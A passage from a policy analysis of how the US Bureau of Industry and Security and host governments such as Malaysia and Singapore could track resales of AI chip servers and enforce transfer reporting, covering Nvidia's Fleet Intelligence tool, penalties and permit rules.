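NVIDIA gave no start date for the Fleet Intelligence requirement. It also did not say which chips the requirement covers or what happens to a neocloud that refuses, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). If the requirement applies only to new orders, the Malaysian company could leave the servers it bought in 2025 out of the system.

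The requirement also covers only neoclouds, companies that rent out their chips. The Malaysian company would have to use the tool if it rents out its chips, but a drug company that bought the servers for its own research would not. The announcement doesn't cover American neoclouds with data centers abroad, or dealers that hold chips between sales.

Fleet Intelligence covers a large number of chips, but probably a small share of the total, since Nvidia sells millions of data center chips a year. It also covers fewer chips than were smuggled into China in 2024, going by Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000. The chips it covers are probably not the ones most likely to go missing, because until now their owners have mostly chosen to install it.

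### What the press has reported

Other measures are known mainly from press reports:

- **Partner status.** Bloomberg reported in early November that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The November 30 announcement went further by covering non-US neoclouds in general.
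- **Chinese business.** Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Other accounts describe the limit as a ban on selling to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. These are different tests, because a cloud company could rent out most of its chips cheaply to Chinese customers and still earn most of its revenue elsewhere.
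- **Refusals by sellers.** CNBC reported a stricter condition, which Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, described. Companies that sell Nvidia chips told neoclouds that they would not supply them if any of the computing power would go to Chinese companies. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter.
- **Customer lists.** The Information reported that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to say who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment, Faisal noted.

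The reports suggest that Nvidia and its distributors already use their control over supply to change how owners abroad behave. But most of the reported conditions concern who rents the chips, and none would require the Malaysian company to report selling its servers to a firm in Osaka.

### What Fleet Intelligence records

A data center that uses Fleet Intelligence installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains AI chips. According to Nvidia's documentation, the agent's readings for each chip include power use, temperature, speed, memory and errors. The agent also monitors the server's main processor, disks, network connections and Nvidia software. It can send the readings to another computer or save them in a local file.

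In the hosted version, the readings go to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia's technical description, the operator sees them on a dashboard, where it can group servers that share a physical or cloud location into "compute zones".

The software estimates a chip's location from how long signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers and back. Reuters described this as about as accurate as locating an internet address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that this type of method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News.

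A location check based on timing could show that a server had gone from Malaysia to Japan, but not that it had moved across town. It might not even identify the right country. The center of Singapore is only about 16 miles from Johor Bahru, Malaysia, so timing alone could not reliably distinguish between the two cities.

Fleet Intelligence can also use attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and its software is intact. The tool works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. But Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reported that it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If the Malaysian company's servers contain H100s, which are Hopper chips, the tool could monitor them but not run this check.

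Nvidia's list of monitored items does not include owners or sales. If the Osaka firm bought the servers and registered them under its own account, Nvidia could probably infer the sale. If the firm never installed the agent, the chips would stop reporting, just as they would if the Malaysian company had switched them off. If the Malaysian company sold the servers to the investment fund in Kuala Lumpur and leased them back, the readings would not change.

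The table shows what Nvidia's announced and reported measures could reveal about a sale, and whether BIS would receive the information.

| Measure | Basis | What it could reveal about a sale | Would BIS receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia's announcement | Chips that move a long way or stop reporting | In an audit; no automatic reports announced |
| Visits after delivery | Nvidia's announcement | Missing servers, if the visit comes after the sale | No routine reports announced |
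| Customer lists | Press reports | Who rents the chips, but not who owns them | No reports of this |
| Limits on Chinese business | Press reports | Nothing about later owners | No reports of this |

*Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Fleet Intelligence records "feed" BIS audits. That may just mean that customers show BIS their records when the agency asks. Nvidia has not said that it will send BIS a live feed or alert the agency when chips stop reporting.

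BIS could demand any records that Nvidia holds, since Nvidia is an American company. But BIS would first need a reason to ask, and a missing signal is most useful in the first few days, while the servers may still be nearby. Nvidia could help by alerting BIS whenever a large group of chips stopped sending signals for a week without explanation. The alert would give BIS a place to start looking, though it would not be a transfer notification.

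### The industry's objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia gave a different impression in private.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said the company could implement the measures but never put it in writing. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarized the interview.

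Foster supports the bill, so his account is not neutral, and nobody else has confirmed it publicly. But Nvidia's later decision to require location software for a whole class of customers makes his account more believable and weakens the argument that companies cannot track chips at all.

The association's objection still has some merit. A tool that works for a cooperative customer may not stop a smuggler, and a small chip designer may not have Nvidia's software or staff. A method accurate to 20 miles is also largely "untested" as a basis for penalties. If BIS fined an owner because a timing estimate put its servers in the wrong place, the owner would have good reason to object.

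These objections apply much less to a transfer notification duty. A seller can report a serial number and the buyer's address without any new technology. The difficulty is getting the seller to report, and location software can help only by making some unreported transfers easier to notice.

Foster said he planned to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips. The system would verify the license before a chip could connect. This might give used-chip buyers a reason to identify themselves, since their chips would be of little use without a license. But it would be far more intrusive than reporting a sale, and foreign governments would probably object to letting the United States decide whether a data center on their territory could operate.

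### Can BIS rely on chipmakers?

Chipmakers can act much faster than governments. Within a week after the remote access rule took effect, newspapers reported that Nvidia had stopped shipments to four countries. The June version of the Chip Security Act would give Commerce a year to issue a final rule.

Nvidia's dominance of the market makes the threat of cutting off supply more serious, because a neocloud that loses access to its chips may have few good alternatives. Nvidia's sales records would also help BIS, especially if server makers could match chips to serial numbers and delivery addresses. BIS could then start with a list of first buyers instead of the empty register in the CNAS draft.

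But strict enforcement can cost Nvidia revenue. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the remote access rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, Faisal reported. Nvidia also wants a broader customer base because its sales increasingly depend on a handful of large buyers, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers*.

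Some of those customers also depend on Nvidia for financial support. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* described how the company supports cloud firms that buy its chips. Nvidia can attach conditions to this support, which gives it another way to make them cooperate. But if it cut off a firm for hiding a sale, Nvidia might lose its own money too.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under US investigation over suspected smuggling, show another limit on chipmakers' leverage. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate on December 3 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also said that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

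If Huang is right, Nvidia failed to notice possible diversion by a direct or closely watched customer, and it would be even less likely to notice what a small reseller did. If people at Nvidia had stronger suspicions than he described, the company had information that BIS needed and a financial reason not to look further. Either way, BIS would need its own source of information. At the hearing, Senator Tim Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

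Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and offered to share information with the government. A smuggler may deceive a company's inspectors, and Nvidia has no power to search a building or compel a witness to answer.

Nvidia can also change its policies at any time. It announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement one day before Huang began three days of questioning in Congress, and it could relax the requirement once the pressure eases. Its arrangements with cloud companies can be unsettled too. In August, less than two months after Nvidia began a financing program for them, the Wall Street Journal reported that it had paused some deals. Partners had resented Nvidia's attempts to influence their business, and some people inside Nvidia were worried about antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia denied pausing the program but said that it "continues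 to evolve", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*.

Customers have their own reasons to be wary. A neocloud's customer list is commercially valuable, and Nvidia finances some rival neoclouds. Foreign governments may also suspect that tracking software gives the United States a way into their data centers. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, and Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches. Nvidia has published the code for the Fleet Intelligence agent, so operators can check what it collects but not how Nvidia or BIS will use the data.

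Nvidia could use its control over supply without collecting the reports itself. Before approving a new order, it could ask the Malaysian company for a BIS receipt showing that the company had reported its earlier sales. The company would not have to tell Nvidia who bought the servers or what they paid. BIS would need a way to issue receipts and check them against its records, since a company could report one sale and hide another.

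## What can the United States do to a foreign owner that does not report?

If a notification rule were in force and the Malaysian company sold its 150 servers to the firm in Osaka without telling BIS, BIS could fine the company or cut it off from American technology. Prosecutors could charge its managers, and banks and repair firms might refuse business involving the servers. Each measure depends on something the company still has or wants, such as money in the United States or a supply of new chips.

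BIS would also have to find out about the sale. In its two most relevant recent cases against foreign companies, it learned of the violations because the companies reported themselves.

### Fines

The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, thinks this is too low to deter violators, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. For the Malaysian company, the limit would still be $60 million if the servers sold for $30 million and BIS counted the whole sale as the transaction. The company could reply that the sale was lawful, that only the missing report broke the rules, and that the limit of about $374,000 should apply.

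BIS can mail its charges to a company abroad. If the company doesn't answer within 30 days, a judge in BIS's administrative process can treat the charges as true. The Malaysian company can therefore be fined even if it ignores the letter, but it may well avoid paying. The US government can sue in an American court and take the company's assets in the United States, but a Malaysian court would probably refuse to collect the fine.

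### Why Bosch and Exyte paid

Two German companies have paid penalties for selling without licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) describes the larger case. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of Bosch's German subsidiaries sold about $72 million worth of sensors and car software to Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. Bosch made most of the sensors in Germany on machines from another non-American company. Those machines were the direct product of US technology or software, so a version of the foreign direct product rule written for Huawei applied to the sensors.

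Bosch agreed to pay $36.2 million, half the value of the sales. BIS's guidelines cap the starting penalty at half the transaction value for companies that disclose less serious violations themselves. BIS also gave Bosch credit for stopping the sales immediately and hiring outside lawyers (LexBlog, 2026).

The other case concerned sales entirely within China. Exyte designs and builds chip factories. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, Exyte's Shanghai subsidiary arranged for local suppliers to deliver 884 flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar items to the chipmaker SMIC Beijing in 2021 and 2022. These in-country transfers needed licenses because SMIC Beijing was on the Entity List. BIS charged Exyte with causing or aiding the suppliers' deliveries, and Exyte settled for $1.5 million in January 2026.

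Both companies had good reasons to pay. BIS made payment a condition of their export privileges, and Bosch risked losing those privileges for a year if it missed the deadline. Bosch has about 490 subsidiaries, and the penalty equaled about three and a half hours of its roughly $90 billion annual revenue. The Department of Justice (2026) also agreed not to prosecute Bosch if it gave up its $11.4 million in profits, and counted most of that amount as paid through the BIS penalty. Exyte builds factories for chipmakers around the world and would struggle to do so without US-controlled equipment.

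The settlements show that BIS can apply its rules to foreign-made goods, and to sales within a single foreign country, when the company wants to keep doing business with American suppliers. They leave open whether a court would agree with BIS, because Exyte accepted BIS's jurisdiction as part of its settlement and neither company contested the charges.

The penalties also give companies mixed incentives to disclose violations. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, paid $252 million in February 2026 for illegal shipments to China. That was twice the value of the shipments and four times the rate Bosch paid. The difference gives a company that expects to be caught a strong reason to come forward. But Troutman Pepper Locke pointed out that Exyte paid more than half the value of its transactions even though it had disclosed them, the goods were low-level items and the distributors were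 remote from the company.

### Criminal charges

A willful violation of the Export Control Reform Act is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that the Malaysian company's managers knew that failing to report was unlawful. Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not willful, even though suppliers had repeatedly warned it. BIS could make willfulness easier to prove by sending owners a letter explaining the duty to report, since a manager who had received one could hardly claim not to know about it.

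Prosecutors would also need custody of the managers. In 2014 they charged Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman accused of supplying Iran's missile program, with using front companies to evade US sanctions. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest, but a decade later he was still at large. His money was easier to reach. American officials seized about $6.9 million linked to his companies from accounts that foreign banks held in the United States. But those payments were allegedly part of a crime. The proceeds of a lawful server sale would be harder to seize if the seller's only violation was failing to report it.

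Malaysia has an extradition treaty with the United States, but it covers only conduct that is a crime in both countries. Failing to send a form to an American agency probably isn't a crime in Malaysia.

A Malaysian manager might run a greater risk of extradition by filing a false report than by filing none. In 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States, which accused her of deceiving a bank. A Canadian court held that the alleged deception could count as fraud in Canada, even though it concerned American sanctions that Canada did not share.

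### The Entity List and denial orders

BIS can put a company on the Entity List without finding its money or arresting its managers. A committee of officials from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. Once the company is listed, BIS usually refuses licenses to supply it.

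Being listed could be ruinous for a data center that wants more Nvidia chips. But the license requirement applies when the listed company is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user, and being the seller doesn't by itself trigger it. If the Malaysian company had kept 50 servers, the listing alone would not stop it from selling them to Osaka too.

BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in transactions subject to the EAR, whether as buyer or seller. It can extend the order to people and companies connected with the offender, which matters if the managers close one firm and open another. Even a suspended order can be useful. Applied Materials, for example, will face a three-year denial if it breaks the terms of its settlement, according to Mondaq.

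The standard denial order also forbids other people to buy certain goods from the company or service them. The ban on buying covers only goods that have been exported from the United States, while the ban on servicing also covers goods that will be. Servers that went from Taiwan to Malaysia through Singapore may fall outside these clauses. BIS would need to rewrite them to cover foreign-made chips.

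Both measures rely on suppliers to recognize what they can't sell. Bosch misread the rules and supplied Huawei for four years. The problem should be smaller for AI chips, because a few companies make nearly all of them and know that the chips are controlled.

Listing has much less effect on a shell company. Grunewald and Fist note that someone can set one up online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while uncovering what it did may take years. By the time BIS lists the company, it may have no chips, staff or plans to buy anything, and its owner can start another.

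In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed entities. It later paused this Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026. Even in force, the rule would not cover a new shell company if an unlisted person owned both it and the listed shell. BIS can list that person, if it can identify them. It can also list an address, as it did with eight in Hong Kong in 2024, but a corporate services office or a data center may have many honest tenants.

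BIS has also slowed its use of the list, adding 143 entities in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). A small distributor might reasonably doubt that BIS would resume adding entities over one missing report.

### Banks, buyers and repair firms

General Prohibition Ten could put pressure on an owner that BIS can't reach directly, because it also forbids others to buy, finance, use or service an item they know is involved in a violation. BIS applied this rule to chips in May 2025, when it warned that using some of Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate the prohibition because Huawei had probably designed or made them in breach of US rules.

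It is less certain that a missing report would have the same effect, because the violation concerns the servers but the sale itself may have been lawful. If BIS took the strict view, the timing in the CNAS draft would produce an odd result. The Malaysian company sells on March 1 and has until April 30 to report. On the day of the sale, a bank or buyer has no violation to know about, unless it already knows that the company plans not to report. By the time the deadline passes, the company has been paid and the firm in Osaka has the servers.

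If the Osaka firm then learned that the seller had never reported, it might no longer be able to use the servers legally. It could ask BIS for permission, but it would bear the burden of the seller's mistake. BIS should write the rule so that a late report from either party lifts the prohibition automatically.

Banks would seldom know that a report was missing, because payment messages would not show it. In guidance from October 2024, BIS said it did not generally expect banks to check every payment for export violations in real time, but it advised them to screen cross-border payments against some of its lists.

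The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could publish the serial numbers of servers whose owners have failed to report. It already keeps a public list of aircraft covered by General Prohibition Ten, and it removed eight Belarusian planes in September 2025 so that companies could maintain them, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). A similar list for servers would warn buyers, lenders and repair firms. But it would do little against a smuggler in China, whose customers already know that the chips are illegal.

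### How would BIS notice the silence?

Because the CNAS draft covers only changes, silence from the Malaysian company could mean that it has sold everything or that nothing has changed. BIS may not know that the company owns servers.

BIS might first learn of the unreported transfer from the firm in Osaka. If that firm sells the servers in 2029 and reports the sale, their serial numbers will appear in BIS's register with no record of how they got to Japan. BIS could then ask the firm who it bought them from. BIS would still be within the five-year limit for bringing a case, but the Malaysian company might have closed by then. Records from Nvidia or a server maker could reveal the transfer sooner, especially if the new owner asked for a repair.

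Inspections would catch few such sales. BIS's checks after shipment cover less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026). The figure doesn't cover Malaysia, but it shows how rarely officials see exported goods even in the places that worry them most. A separate audit by the same office found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments to check and followed up on possible violations.

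A register would make each check more useful. Grunewald and Fist found 57 advertisements for controlled servers and 75 for individual cards on Chinese websites. Some were probably fake, but with the serial number of even one genuine server, BIS could find the owner named in the register and question them.

Employees are another possible source of information. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to pay people who report export violations, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for financial violations. The SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people and received reports from at least 130 countries. Its awards are 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. Under the same formula, if BIS fined the Malaysian company $5 million and collected nothing, a warehouse worker in Johor who exposed the sale might get nothing either. A fixed reward, paid from fines on other companies, would work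 better.

BIS could also require every owner to confirm once a year which chips it has, even if nothing has changed. BIS would then notice a missed confirmation, whereas an owner that files no transfer report may simply have had no transfers to report. BIS would have to build its first list of owners from suppliers' records. A dishonest owner could still lie, but only by giving BIS a false written statement.

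### Who would investigate?

BIS has considerably more money for enforcement than when Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025. They put its enforcement budget at $55 million in 2024. The budget rose to $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Free Press Journal, and to $122 million in 2026, according to testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

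| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

The 25 officials overseas cover the whole world, and Kessler did not say how many work in Southeast Asia, where Grunewald and Fist had found only one. He called his enforcement staff "spread too thin" and said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

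Congress may not provide everything he wants. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposed $414.2 million for BIS as a whole, less than the $450 million the agency requested, according to Torres Trade Law. BIS would also need time to turn more money into experienced investigators. The GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce, although its funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024.

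Agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) were already handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). If a transfer register produced 200 suspicious gaps a year, they would equal the leads of more than ten agents. Many would be typing errors or late forms, so BIS would need software and clerks to sort them before an agent opened a file.

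The same agency must now enforce the November 2026 license requirements in Malaysia and four other countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) observed that BIS had not shown how much of the diversion problem needed new licenses and how much it could solve by better enforcing existing rules.

### Would small distributors report?

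Grunewald and Fist are probably right that fear of fines and listing would make an honest distributor report, if it knows about the rule. Suppose being listed would cost a Singapore dealer $3 million in future profits. Even a 1 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $30,000, far more than the cost of filling in a spreadsheet.

A buyer might, however, offer the dealer an extra $500,000 not to report the transfer. Reporting would then be the more profitable choice only if the dealer saw more than about a 17 percent chance of being caught and listed. BIS's inspection record gives little reason to think the risk is that high. Fines add little deterrence if the dealer has no American assets.

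Owners may fail to report out of ignorance as often as out of greed. A Bosch employee confused the foreign direct product rule with a separate test based on a product's share of American content, and managers relied on his email for years. One contractor told a Bosch subsidiary in 2020 to assume that the rule applied to its work, and in 2023 a prospective supplier refused to let its products go to Huawei without authorization. If a company with 400,000 employees could misunderstand an existing rule, a dealer with six could easily miss a new reporting duty.

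A notification rule would be simpler, since the dealer would only need to know that its servers were on a list, but someone would have to tell the dealer. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. For small foreign firms, a notice in Malay or Mandarin packed with each server might do more good than a larger maximum fine.

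Kessler said that BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But the landmark settlements he named were with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, large companies with a lot to lose in the United States. These settlements are weak evidence of how well penalties would work against a dealer in Penang who sells for cash and has never had an American customer.

### The cost of listing a company for a missing report

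Listing the Malaysian company for one missing report could do more harm than the failure to report. Suppose it sold only 100 of its servers and rents the other 50 to a hospital and a local bank. Once it is on the list, its suppliers may be unable to send replacement parts. The hospital and the bank, which had no part in the sale, would then get worse service as chips fail.

The listing would also leave the 50 servers in the data center, and the company would have lost its best reason to cooperate with American officials. Getting off the list requires a unanimous committee vote, so the company might decide that answering BIS's questions was pointless. It might also become more willing to sell to a buyer who planned to send the servers to China.

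A warning letter with a 30-day deadline would be a better first step. If the company still didn't report, BIS could hold up the company's next license application or propose a fine that it would suspend once the report arrived. BIS could also use the Unverified List, a milder measure for companies whose legitimacy it can't confirm. It should save listing and denial orders for owners that lie, ignore repeated demands or hide a sale to a prohibited buyer.

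Too much leniency can also weaken enforcement. Kessler complained that many companies used to treat export penalties as an ordinary business expense, and a smuggler could use a 30-day grace period to move the chips. BIS should therefore be able to skip the warning when it has evidence of diversion. It can already issue a temporary denial order without a hearing to prevent an imminent violation.

### What BIS could do to the Malaysian seller

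The table shows how these tools apply to the unreported sale to Osaka, assuming that the new rule clearly covers reexports and that nobody sent the servers on to China.

| Tool | If the company wants more chips | If it is closing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | It will probably settle | BIS will probably collect nothing |
| Criminal charges | Possible if silence was willful, but extradition is unlikely | The same |
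| Entity List | It loses most lawful supplies of new chips | Almost no effect |
| Denial order | It can't lawfully buy chips or sell its remaining ones | Matters mainly if BIS also names the managers |
| General Prohibition Ten | Lenders and buyers may ask about past sales | The Osaka firm bears most of the risk |

If the company had instead sold the servers to another Malaysian user without a license, BIS could charge it with an unlicensed transfer under the November 2026 rule. The buyer would be subject to the same license requirement and might also be liable under General Prohibition Ten.

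For the sale to Osaka, BIS would do better to act before the seller is paid. It could require the seller to file the report in advance and the buyer to obtain a receipt from BIS before taking delivery. The Osaka firm could then hold back the $30 million until it had the receipt, which would give even a seller that was closing down a reason to report. This would work only if BIS issued receipts within a day or two and the buyer cared about owning the servers lawfully, since a buyer working for a smuggler would pay without a receipt.

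## Could other governments impose the duty themselves?

A government can far more easily make companies on its own territory report than the United States can. On June 24, 2025, BIS officials visited Megaspeed in Singapore to check on exported servers, and the company could have refused to see them. The same day, Singapore police interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive and impounded her passport, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

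In May 2025 the Commerce Department also asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). So the US government could question the American supplier and Singapore could question the buyer, but the servers had gone on to Malaysia, where neither government could count them on its own authority.

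### What a host state can do

To find out what had happened to the 150 servers, Malaysian officials could order the company to produce its sales records, and could enter the data center under a warrant to read the serial numbers on the racks. Customs officers could hold the servers at the airport. Prosecutors could charge the managers without having to extradite them, and the government could collect a fine from a Malaysian bank account.

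The host state also controls the land, planning approval and large supply of electricity that a data center needs. Malaysia could approve a data center on the condition that its operator reports every server a tenant brings in or takes out. It has approved 117 data center projects, so it could collect most of the information from a fairly small number of operators. Operators would notice a truck leaving with 150 servers even if the owner didn't report it, but they would not notice a sale in which the servers stay in their racks.

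A legislature could also provide that selling a registered server has no legal effect until the sale is recorded, as many countries do with land. Buyers would then insist on recording the sale, because otherwise they would not own what they had paid for. BIS has no comparable power over property in Malaysia.

These powers also stop at the border. Singapore police suspected that Megaspeed's servers had been moved on from Malaysia, but could not confirm this from the company's own declarations. They needed records from the United States and the countries that received the servers. Supermicro, which supplied servers, gave limited cooperation, and repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI brought little help. None of the six people still under investigation had been in Singapore since the case began.

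### A register, borrowed rules or shared data

A host state could pass its own reporting law and keep its own register of controlled chips. This is the least politically awkward option, because a Malaysian company, for example, would report to its own government. The law could cover a sale between two local firms, a lease, or a move across town without raising the question of whether US export law extends that far. But BIS would get the information only if the host state chose to share it.

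Alternatively, the host state could enforce American conditions through its own law, for example by making it an offense to break a BIS license condition or by refusing to approve a data center whose owner ignored one. Malaysia did something like this in November 2026, after BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), Malaysia ordered operators across its approved projects not to host the seven firms, lease capacity to them or do business with them. This went beyond the American measure, since an Entity List designation does not ordinarily stop a landlord from renting out space. The drawback is that the host state would have to amend its law whenever Washington changed its rules. A government that had written the AI Diffusion Rule into its own law in early 2025 would have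 had to repeal it within months.

Governments could also keep their current laws and agree to exchange customs and ownership records. Each would then enforce its own rules with better information.

The closest model comes from tax law. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 required foreign banks to tell the US government about accounts held by Americans, and many banks replied that their countries' privacy laws forbade it. The usual solution was an agreement between governments under which banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the United States. Singapore and Malaysia have signed such agreements. Banks had a strong reason to want them, because the United States would otherwise withhold 30 percent of certain payments to them. A similar arrangement for chips would have the Malaysian company report to a ministry in Kuala Lumpur that it already deals with,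 instead of to BIS.

Arrangements modeled on the tax agreements could also be one-sided. Under those agreements, the United States has generally sent back less information than it receives, and governments in Southeast Asia already complain of something similar with chips.

### Malaysia's permit for AI chips

Malaysia's permit rule comes closest to transfer notification. On July 14, 2025, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that all exports, transshipments and transits of these chips required a Strategic Trade Permit, effective immediately. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. It described the requirement as a way to close regulatory gaps while it considered adding the chips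 to the list.

MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* gives the details. The directive covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, some less powerful ones, and computers that contain them. The thresholds closely follow the American ones, and the category codes, 3U090 and 4U090, resemble the US codes. The exporter must email the ministry a form at least 30 days before shipping, and officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. The directive also applies in free trade zones.

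If the Malaysian company sells its 150 servers to the firm in Osaka, it would fill in a form much like the CNAS spreadsheet:

| | Malaysian form | CNAS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Malaysia's trade ministry | BIS |
| When | 30 days before shipment | Up to two months after the transfer |
| Buyer's name and address | Yes, as the end user | Yes |
| Operator of the new site | No | Yes |
| Serial numbers | No, only models and quantity | Yes |
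| Local sale or move | Not covered | Covered |

Malaysia also uses the form to ask whether the country of origin has authorized the re-export, and the form's checklist includes a US license "if applicable". Malaysia is therefore already collecting evidence of compliance with American rules, although it does not say it will refuse every shipment that lacks this evidence.

A company that knowingly breaks section 12 faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $4.9 million), and a manager faces up to ten years in prison. A company that breaks it without intent could still have to pay RM10 million. These fines are smaller than those BIS can threaten, but Malaysia can collect them.

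It is less clear when the duty applies. Under the statement, all exports need a permit, but section 12 requires notice only if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that the goods will be misused or go to a "restricted activity". The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim pointed out that the Act defines this as activity that supports weapons of mass destruction, or dealing with people engaged in it. The firm concluded in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no such suspicion need not give notice.

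The ministry's guideline, however, tells exporters to complete the form if the product meets the technical specification. A careful company would file, but one that sold chips to a Chinese chatbot developer could argue in court that nobody was building a missile. Malaysia could remove this argument by putting AI chips on its ordinary control list, which it was still reviewing when it issued the directive.

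Rahmat Lim also noted that the directive is not limited to chips of US origin, despite the title of the ministry's statement. The wider scope is useful because an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan might not count as American for customs purposes.

### What Malaysia has caught

Malaysian customs officers have used the permit requirement, mostly against goods in transit. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers in the free commercial zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026). The paperwork described the servers as computer components, and they were headed elsewhere in Asia without a permit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

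On October 15, officers stopped another 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, in the airport's free trade zone. They linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June, and called in a Malaysian firm that had handled the shipment, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

If each server held eight chips, the two seizures stopped about 800 chips, well under 1 percent of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for smuggling into China in 2024. The seizures show that Malaysian customs will act on the rule, and prosecutors may have a simpler case over the false descriptions than under section 12. But the seizures provide little evidence of whether data center owners file the form when they resell.

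Malaysia knows even less about chips that stay in the country. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that it requires no license to import them and does not require data centers to say who their end users are. On December 1 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. He asked how Washington could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips".

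Malaysia could answer much of that question itself by requiring importers to register. Every server that enters lawfully passes through its customs, and an import form could record the serial numbers and the address of the data center. An American list would help most with the servers that arrived before such records existed, including the 150 from 2025.

### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore is more guarded. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but expects companies to take them into account and will not tolerate fraud to get around them. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated this in Canberra on November 24, 2026. The journalist Wong Pei Ting reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) that the prime minister said his government was working on "a mechanism where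 America can do its own enforcement". He did not explain how it would work.

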